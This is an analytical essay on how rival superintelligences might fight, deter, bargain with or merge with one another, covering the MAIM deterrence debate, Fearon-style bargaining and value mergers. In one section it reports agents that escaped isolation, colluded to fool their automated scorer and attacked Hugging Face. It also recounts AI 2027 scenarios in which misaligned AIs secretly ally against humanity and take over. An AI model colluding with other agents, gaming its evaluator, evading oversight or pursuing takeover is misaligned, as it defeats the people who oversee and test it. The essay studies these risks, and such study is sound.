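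Suppose an aligned superintelligence has 40 per cent of the world's resources and two misaligned ones have 30 per cent each. Any two of them can overpower the third, so strength alone doesn't determine which two will ally. The misaligned pair could attack the aligned system and divide its resources. But whichever of the two was weaker after that war would then face the other alone, so the aligned system might be able to offer one of them a safer deal.

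### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about how readily AI systems cooperate without permission. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

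Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated system that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company.

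The incident is strong evidence that separating AI systems on paper doesn't keep them apart, and that large-scale cooperation can begin without anyone planning it. It is much weaker evidence about alliances between rivals. The agents had a common objective, so a trick that helped one could help them all, whereas two superintelligences dividing up the Earth would each get less if the other got more. Most of the agents were also copies of one internal OpenAI model. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, estimates that the other model he names, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The closest parallel is therefore a single misaligned system running as hundreds of copies. An aligned superintelligence that found one copy would have to assume that others existed and were already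 in touch.

The investigation also ran into the problem of trust that Byrnes had raised. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

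### What the defender has on its side

An aligned system would have advantages of its own. If it came first, it might have far more computing power than any later rival, and a rival that had to hide could not easily build large data centres. The hidden rival in the example, which doubles its resources every month, still has only about 6 per cent of the leader's resources after a year. A leader that detected it by then would have a good chance of stopping it, but detection alone is not enough. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

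A lawful defender can also get help that an outlaw can't. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. For example, the police could shut down a data centre on behalf of an aligned system, whereas a misaligned one would have to trick or blackmail someone into doing it.

Defence may be easier than attack, at least in some areas. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. With more advanced technology, people might have tiny air filters inside their bodies and could get instructions for tuning their immune systems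 as soon as anyone discovered a new pathogen.

Buterin is right that a scenario shouldn't speed up only the attacker. But somebody would still have to order the filters before the attack, and filters would not stop an asteroid. Defenders also can't rely on Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding that growing investment eventually favours them, because an attacker would look for a kind of conflict in which defenders haven't invested.

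Herd thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments, much as the world has so far survived nine nuclear powers. He doesn't expect this to last indefinitely unless the superintelligences find ways to cooperate that nobody has thought of yet.

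## The view that rivals can deter each other

Herd's comparison with the nuclear powers assumes that several governments already have a superintelligence. The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would keep all of them from getting a superintelligence. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025. They hope a government will not try to gain dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

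### Why rivals would sabotage a project

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning and answer the proposal's critics. Like Aschenbrenner, they think that a state with the only superintelligence might be able to defeat even a nuclear power. That state's promises to use AI peacefully would not reassure rivals such as Russia. If it lost control of the system, its rivals and allies would be in danger regardless of those promises. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of losing control, so a hostile government would still be threatened by an American superintelligence that reliably does what Americans want.

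Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Rivals would respond to one in escalating steps, beginning with espionage and moving on to covert sabotage that spoils the training of a model, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

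Several measures are meant to keep this from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they consider threatening and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Eventually they would inspect each other's data centres and depend less on spies.

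These measures would require governments to leave some of their most valuable property exposed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI system but weak enough for foreign states to watch and sabotage the project. It is hard to see how a laboratory could be open to Chinese spies without also being open to others.

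The proposal is also a prediction, which has been stated in different ways. The original paper claims that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written in the voice of the paper's authors, expects it to become the default. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction from the recommendation and estimates its probability, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The combined probability is about 25 per cent. These figures are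 one analyst's judgment, and a six-month delay falls far short of permanent prevention.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it afterwards, but the two arrangements are less similar than their names suggest.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
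| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear strike, which is hard to miss | Signs that AI is taking over AI research |
| Source of stability | Forces that survive a first strike | Projects that stay open to sabotage |
| Cost to the offender | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict escalates |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states have something better |

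Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it is unfair to judge a system of pre-emption by the standards of retaliation. The critics they are answering include Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Delaney had objected that victims of sabotage might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a government whether or not it could identify the saboteur. That seems right as long as the government knows that sabotage occurred. If the engineers think a bug caused a training run to fail, they will try to fix it and start again.

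Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM, he argues, makes the first strike official policy. He and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinizing the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia.

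Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would cause this fear with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They are right that countries can fear falling behind without MAIM, but leaving data centres exposed increases what an attacker can gain by surprise, which makes war more likely in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The danger is smaller if the attacker destroys only data centres, because the victim can still retaliate with its nuclear weapons.

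### A line that everyone can see

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) as his opinion, not its own. The essay tests the proposal against conditions for deterrence that he draws partly from Mazarr's earlier work. A deterring state needs a clear red line, a way of seeing when someone crosses it, and the means to respond. It must also convince others that it is willing to respond. The penalty has to outweigh what the offender stands to gain, and the offender has to care about losses and gains.

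MAIM's main red line is the intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks that this is about as late as a state could act, because AI that writes software by itself is only a short step from AI that does AI research by itself. A developer could take that step gradually, so that no single day's progress seemed to justify an attack. It might also cross the line unintentionally, since a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Abecassis also says a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections suggest it would take months or years.

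They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who have to guess what would get them shot down. These examples show that a vague threat can work when crossing the line brings little benefit, but they are weaker evidence that it would work when crossing the line could bring world domination.

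Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Foreign governments could see a violation more easily and would have longer to respond, but everyone would have to wait for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the difficulty of detecting when a rival has crossed the line. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and AI developers with R1, a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. China might also buy large numbers of chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and the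 United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

If real bids were rare, many of the alarms raised by even a good intelligence service would be false. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid. The service detects 90 per cent of real bids and wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of years without one. When it raises the alarm, the chance that a rival is making a bid is only about 27 per cent. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms, but the service would miss more real bids.

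Arnold adds that a state trying to avoid sabotage has a strong reason to spread false information about its progress, and that a spy sent to watch a project can also steal from it. Even the developer may not know enough about its own progress, and a foreign spy may know less.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, yet without inspections a government may not know when to carry it out. The government could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence and inspection developing together, with governments relying on spying and cyberattacks at first. They doubt that wary governments would adopt inspections without such pressure.

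Barnett and Scher say that governments must be able to notice and stop a dangerous project before it can break out, meaning secretly advance AI beyond the permitted level. If spies need three months to notice a project and a government needs two more to act, a breakout must take less than five months to succeed. States could gain time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as navies destroyed existing ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if someone has already built AI systems that can do AI research, a breakout may be quick even with few chips. Governments might then have to delete those systems, and proving that no copy remained would be difficult.

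### Means, will and penalty

Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI projects easy to damage. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to hide underground easily, their chips come through fragile supply chains, and security at most laboratories was very lax when they wrote. But damaging a project is easier than stopping it. As Abecassis notes, engineers who discover that someone has tampered with a model can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never halted them, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited.

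Stopping a large national AI effort might mean hitting hundreds of targets, and Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could do that in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Sabotage might also get harder as it is repeated. Barnett and Scher ask what happens when each side has used up its methods and the other has learned to defend against them.

A rival might also be unwilling to strike. Barnett and Scher list precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic research and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and North Korea could not have retaliated on anything like the scale China could. Bombing a data centre in a major nuclear power would be unprecedented. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp the danger, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.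 Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say the description fits the bid for dominance better. Whether the threat deters depends on whether the other side expects an attack, not on who is right about the ethics.

Schelling's distinction between deterring a rival from acting and compelling it to stop suggests that threats would also work less well against a project already under way. A government that has spent several years and a trillion dollars on a project would be reluctant to switch it off.

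The RAND critics' objection to the penalty is that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose a government values holding back at 60 and dominance at 100. If sabotage would return it to 60, any chance of achieving dominance makes the attempt worthwhile. If a failed attempt would leave it at 50, because it had wasted money and made enemies, it will hold back only if sabotage works more than 80 per cent of the time. Fear that its rival will win the race might lower the value of holding back to 30 and of a failed attempt to 20. Sabotage would then have to work about 88 per cent of the time to deter it.

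A heavier penalty could make up for unreliable sabotage, but Abecassis worries that this would mean attacking targets other than AI projects and risking a wider war. In MAIM's favour, he notes that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the expected payoff was favourable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would be useful even against a government that refused to give up. The government would have to divert money from research to protect its data centres, and by persisting it would reveal its intentions to everyone else. In that case MAIM would have delayed the government without deterring it.

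### Resilience instead of sabotage

Later proposals from RAND go in the opposite direction. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its data centres, watch its rivals closely and keep up with them in research. Putting a data centre in a bunker would help keep the peace under his plan, whereas under MAIM it would be a provocation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War.

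The choice between them depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so no government would suddenly face an all-powerful rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If Mazarr is right, MAIM would risk a war to prevent something that wasn't going to happen, but if he is wrong, the bunkers he proposes could protect a project that nobody outside could stop, even if its AI was misaligned.

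Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, further object to sabotage because two governments might stop trying to dominate each other and still rush to build superintelligence for the money. They rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. They would rather use the threat of sabotage, if it arises, as a step towards an international system for halting dangerous AI development.

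### Why racing might be self-defeating

Deterrence would be easier if governments had less desire to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that informed governments shouldn't want to race. They grant the assumptions that motivate a race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and want above all to survive. But if superintelligence is that powerful, other states have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The superintelligence could also destroy the state that built it if that state failed to control it. Even if the United States built it first and controlled it, whoever directed it would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

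A state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its adversaries didn't understand what was at stake, it could keep the project secret, or its adversaries believed they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible because the project would be so large. The third means a close race, which the state might lose.

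They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The following invented payoffs to one government illustrate the idea.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because of the dangers of war, lost control and tyranny. The government does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. Inspections can therefore prevent a race by making the government more confident that its rival will hold back. If racing alone were worth 5, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would do better by racing, whatever it expected its rival to do. Inspections would then work only if they came with penalties.

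Which game governments are playing depends on what they believe. Better alignment could make cooperation harder, because a government confident of controlling its superintelligence would have one less reason to hold back. The possibility of war would remain, and here MAIM and the trust argument support each other, because a believable threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they think a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Abecassis's point about general capabilities suggests otherwise. If the same models write commercial software and improve AI, inspectors can't rely on finding a separate project.

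### If a project finishes in secret

MAIM works by preventing superintelligence, so it offers little guidance on living with one. It would hinder an aligned system as much as a misaligned one. An aligned superintelligence could still emerge if the powers agreed to develop AI slowly together, which Delaney describes as the case for MAIM. It could also emerge if one power evaded the others. Delaney mentions underground data centres and training spread over many sites as ways a project might survive sabotage. These methods could also help hide a project.

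Once such a project succeeds, rivals can no longer deter the creation of superintelligence. They have to deter its use, and for that they need forces that the superintelligence cannot disable first. Mazarr proposes to do this by preserving many ways of retaliating. It is hard to predict whether nuclear forces would survive a superintelligent attack, but governments would have to act on some assumption about this before they knew. Katzke and Futerman observe that if a state can still be deterred after it has built superintelligence, it never had a decisive advantage. Its rivals then have much less reason to attack the project early. But if they expect retaliation to fail, the last safe moment to attack is before the project finishes, and a government that isn't sure when that will be may attack on weak evidence.

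The owner of a finished superintelligence might prefer to reassure its rivals. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would agree to such strict limits on itself. China would also need some way to check that the system followed the instructions China had been shown.

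## The view that superintelligences will bargain and merge their goals

If two powers each have a superintelligence and neither can safely disarm the other, they can still make a deal. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on a division that reflects who would probably win. Human governments often miss such deals, but the hopeful view is that superintelligences would find them, and might even replace themselves with a single system that serves the goals of both.

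### Why war leaves room for a deal

The standard argument comes from political science. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, treats war as a lottery in which both sides incur losses by taking part. Suppose A and B both want the same territory, and A would win all of it with probability 0.7. Each side would also suffer losses from fighting equal to 0.1 of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B. A will accept any share above 0.6, and B will accept any split that gives A less than 0.8, so both sides prefer any split between those two points to war.

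In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' losses from fighting are c_A and c_B, this bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the two losses, so some deal is always better for both sides than fighting, even if one side is much stronger.

The result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over which prince should be king of Spain, and in principle the candidates could have taken turns. Mafia bosses have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

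Fearon measures the cost of war relative to the prize, and for superintelligences that ratio could be tiny. If two of them were fighting over all the galaxies they could ever reach, a misaligned system might count the ruin of the Earth as a loss of only a thousandth of the total. With costs of 0.001 on each side, the range shrinks to between 0.699 and 0.701. A deal is still possible, but a small disagreement about strength can prevent it. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.71 and B puts A's chance at 0.69, A will demand at least 0.709 and B will offer at most 0.691. With costs of 0.1, they could disagree by that much and still settle easily.

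### One successor in place of two rivals

Dividing the prize leaves two armed powers who must go on watching each other. A value merger would leave only one. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this in a message to a mailing list, *trade or merge?* (2008), which compared AI systems with companies. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and do without information that the other side keeps to itself. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but have to pay managers who may serve their own interests. AI systems could avoid that problem too, because they could build the manager themselves:

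1. They agree on how much weight each side's goals will have.
2. They design a successor that maximizes the weighted sum w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B, where w is the weight on A's goals and U_A and U_B measure how much A and B value an outcome.
3. Each side checks that the successor will really do this.
4. Both sides transfer all their information and resources to it.

Dai thought the check would be much easier than finding out what an existing AI wants, because both sides could inspect the successor while building it. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Minds that couldn't merge might instead rewrite their own goals to match, with a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so. But that process might stop when only two groups were left, since no third party would remain.

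In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members each have consistent preferences between gambles. If the group's own preferences are equally consistent, and the group never goes against its members when they are unanimous, then it must act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities, though the theorem does not specify the weights.

Contributors to the LessWrong forum, where the idea caught on, have pointed out that an AI may not have a utility function to add to another's. Today's systems are neural networks, and nobody can extract a formula for their goals. Such systems might still negotiate over a successor and train it together, but each side would find it harder to check that the successor matched the agreement.

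### When the sum gives one side everything

A weighted sum can also produce a result that one side would never accept. Suppose A and B both want as much as possible of the same matter, and each values the last ton as highly as the first. If the successor gives A's goals a weight of 0.7 and B's a weight of 0.3, each ton adds more to the sum when it goes to A, so the successor gives A everything. If A's weight is below 0.5, it gives B everything, and at exactly 0.5 it is indifferent between divisions. No weight guarantees the 70–30 split that both sides prefer to war.

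The parties could avoid this by designing the successor so that it must use 70 per cent of the matter for A's goals. They could also hold a lottery before building it, with a 70 per cent chance that it will serve only A. The lottery gives both sides the same odds as the war without the destruction, but an aligned system would be risking everyone it protects on a single draw.

Some AIs could merge their goals only by holding a lottery first. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips and another that wants the same amount of staples. Neither values a smaller amount, so no division can satisfy both. Suppose their merged successor could make enough paperclips with probability 0.90 or enough staples with probability 0.89. It would make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to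 merge. A coin toss would give each AI a nearly even chance of getting what it wants, but a successor that maximizes expected utility will not toss a coin when one option is even slightly better. The two AIs would therefore have to toss it before merging. Dai took this as a sign that standard decision theory suits individuals better than agents acting for a group.

### Gains from wanting different things

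Mergers are more attractive when the parties don't want the same matter for incompatible purposes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce wild animals' suffering. If they fight for control on equal terms, each side's expected value is 50. If they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that disturb nature least, each gets 60 for certain.

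Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies the same idea to the whole accessible universe. People with common-sense values might turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, might take all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one group was much smaller than the other.

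The following invented numbers show how this could work between an aligned system, which cares mostly about the galaxy where people live, and a rival that wants raw materials.

| | Value of the Milky Way | Value of all other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned system | 90 | 10 |
| Rival | 1 | 99 |

Splitting everything evenly would be worth 50 to each side. If the aligned system took the Milky Way and the rival took the rest, the aligned system would get 90 and the rival 99. A successor that maximized a weighted sum of their two goals would choose this division for any weight on the aligned system's goals between about 1 and 91 per cent, so the two sides would hardly need to argue about the weight.

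The same resources can sometimes serve both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society that is both blissful and wise. They expect much smaller gains between parties who always want more resources and each have a very particular use for them. Similar values can even reduce the gains. Two people who both care about worship but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two misaligned AIs that each wanted to fill the universe with their own favourite kind of computer would have the same problem.

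### Disagreeing about the facts

Differences in belief cause another problem for a successor with fixed weights. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the money needed to try one combination would otherwise be worth 2. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because it expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and leave the safe shut. The original AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

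Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a machine with two owners must behave if its plan cannot be improved for one owner without becoming worse for the other. The machine has to judge each owner's prospects by that owner's beliefs. It also has to shift its priorities over time towards whichever owner's beliefs better predict what it observes.

Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them, and a whole one is worth 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

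No fixed weights produce this bet, but the robot can produce it by starting with a weight of 0.5 on each owner and multiplying each weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot saw. If the robot sees a red cake, the weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob, so Alice gets the cake. If Alice and Bob had held the same beliefs, their weights would have stayed in the same proportion, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

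After three observations like this, the ratio would be 729 to 1. A government that merged its aligned superintelligence with a rival's might therefore lose nearly all its influence over the successor because its own system had been wrong about physics. It would have accepted the bet expecting to win. Superintelligences that shared their evidence might disagree less often, and Critch's result applies only to disagreements that remain once each side knows what the other believes.

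### What sets the weights

Efficiency doesn't determine how much each side gets. As Critch notes, a machine that serves one owner and ignores the other is efficient in this sense, because any change that helped the neglected owner would leave the favoured one worse off. The neglected owner would refuse such a deal. How much each side can demand depends on its outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed.

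In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If each side values its share in proportion to its size, each gets its outside option plus half of what they save by agreeing. In the first example, war was worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, and peace saves the remaining 0.2, so Nash's solution gives A 0.7 and B 0.3.

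Caring about people weakens an aligned system's bargaining position. Suppose A is aligned and war would reduce its payoff by 0.25, because people would die, but would reduce B's by only 0.05. War is now worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B. Peace avoids the combined loss of 0.3, and splitting that equally gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. A is as likely as before to win a war, but it gives up another tenth of everything because it has more to lose by fighting. The same asymmetry is a problem for Christiano's strategy-stealing argument.

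Nash's rule is only one idea of a fair deal. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* mentions another, maximizing the total of the two sides' payoffs, and warns that separately trained systems might learn conflicting ideas of fairness. Oesterheld favours impartial weights for civilizations so far apart that they could cooperate only by reasoning alike. They could not fight one another, so they would have no reason to base the weights on who would win a war. Rivals on Earth would find it harder to ignore who would win.

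### The settlements in *AI 2027*

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario that Buterin criticized, AIs make a deal. In the ending where the leading American company keeps racing, the American system Agent-5 and the Chinese system DeepCent-2 are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals. In 2028 they secretly agree to support each other against humanity. Each then persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the resulting arms race gives the AIs factories and robots.

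In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which a successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Its goal will supposedly be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The AIs design Consensus-1 and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as America replaces Agent-5 on all its chips. This closely resembles Dai's procedure, and the compromise is genuine, but the goals it combines are the AIs' own. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. The monitors could confirm that the chips were running the agreed program, but this didn't protect people because they didn't know the program's goals.

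In the other ending, the company slows down, shuts off its misaligned system and builds new ones whose reasoning people can follow. America ends up with a superintelligence that is loyal to the officials in charge of it, while China's is misaligned and weaker. The Americans give the Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The weaker party gets something the stronger one hardly needs, as in the table of galaxies.

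AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race, in which a misaligned American system called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Agent-4 then joins forces with the Chinese system Deep-1 in something like a corporate merger. They run hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems throughout the Chinese company instead of building a successor, and make the copies depend on one another so that neither side can betray the other. Agent-4 later weighs a takeover against a deal with humans. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy, the scenario's final treaty limits Agent-4 to 25 per cent of the resources of space and Deep-1, by then called Deep-2, to 50 per cent, and lets people decide how to distribute the rest. These scenarios are fiction, so they are better evidence that such deals make sense than that they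 will happen.

### What an aligned system would give away

A merger would end a rival's separate existence, but the rival's goals would still determine part of the future. The merged system would no longer be strictly aligned, because it would have some aims that nobody on the human side endorsed. People might still endorse the deal as better than a war, but they would have to decide before handing over their resources, because afterwards they would have nothing to bargain with.

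How much an aligned superintelligence loses by making a concession depends on what makes the future good. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on some moral views, a small fraction of all resources would be enough for a nearly ideal future. On those views, an aligned system could let a rival have most of the galaxies and lose very little. For a total utilitarian, however, giving up 40 per cent of the galaxies means losing about 40 per cent of the value the future could have.

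But a party that is easily satisfied can be bargained down to a small share. Suppose people could have 95 per cent of what they want with only 1 per cent of the resources. Their system would rather accept that 1 per cent than fight a war that it had a 70 per cent chance of winning. A rival that knew this could offer little more than 1 per cent. If total utilitarianism later turned out to be right, the system would have given away almost everything.

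The rival might also plan to do something worse than waste its share, such as creating suffering minds. The aligned system could demand a ban on this and offer more resources in return. But if it showed that it would give up resources for such a ban, other rivals would have a reason to threaten the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

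They nevertheless think that, if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, trade and compromise are the most likely way to reach that range. This requires some of the people with power at the time of the bargain to have the right values and want to act on them. The timing of the bargain also matters. If war would cost each side 0.1, an aligned system with a 90 per cent chance of winning would get 0.9 under Nash's rule, but only 0.7 if it waited until its chance had fallen to 70 per cent.

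## The view that civilizations should hide or strike first

The AIs in *AI 2027* can make their deal because they can talk to each other and design their successor together. Civilizations a hundred light-years apart would need two centuries to exchange one question and answer, and neither could send an inspector to check what the other was building. Some writers think that civilizations in this position would hide rather than bargain, and would attack without warning if they found anyone else.

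The best-known version of this idea comes from Liu Cixin's science fiction novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). Liu compares the universe to a dark forest and each civilization to an armed hunter creeping through it. The hunter shoots whatever he finds, even an infant or an old man, because he can't be sure what it will do to him. If civilizations behaved this way, the survivors would all be keeping quiet. That would solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found other civilizations in a universe that seems big and old enough to hold many.

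### Liu's argument

Liu starts from two axioms: a civilization's first need is to survive, and civilizations keep growing but the total amount of matter in the universe does not. He then uses two further ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, to conclude that civilizations kill one another.

The chain of suspicion is a Hobbesian trap between civilizations. When civilization A finds civilization B, it can't tell whether B is hostile or might attack out of fear. Even if each believes the other is peaceful, A may doubt that B believes A is peaceful, and so on. Governments on Earth can make the trap less dangerous by trading, exchanging visits and watching each other for years. But A and B can only send messages, and a hostile civilization would send friendly ones too.

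Ignoring B would be unsafe for A even if B were weak, because of the technological explosion. People developed modern technology in about three hundred years, which is almost nothing on the timescale of the universe, so a civilization that looks primitive could overtake A before A's next message arrives. Talking to B might also set off the explosion. Lane adds in *Self-Preservation and Information* that B could reveal A's position to a third civilization stronger than both, either by accident or to harm A.

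A can therefore contact B, do nothing, or destroy B. Contact would reveal A's location to a possible enemy. If A does nothing, B may grow and find A anyway. Destroying B at once would end the danger from B. Every civilization can reason this way about every other, so each also has a reason to stay hidden.

### Deadly probes and other forerunners

Parts of this argument are much older than the novel. *The 'Great Silence'*, a 1983 review of explanations for the Fermi paradox by the physicist and novelist David Brin, included one that he called deadly probes. His popular account, *Xenology*, traces the idea to science fiction. Fred Saberhagen's berserkers are killing machines that some civilization might release by accident. Gregory Benford imagined a paranoid species that deliberately filled the galaxy with self-replicating probes, which would home in on any new radio signals and bomb their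 source. A lecturer's summary of the 1983 review supposes that one species in 10,000 is paranoid enough to do this, which would give the other 9,999 good reason to be careful with their radio transmitters.

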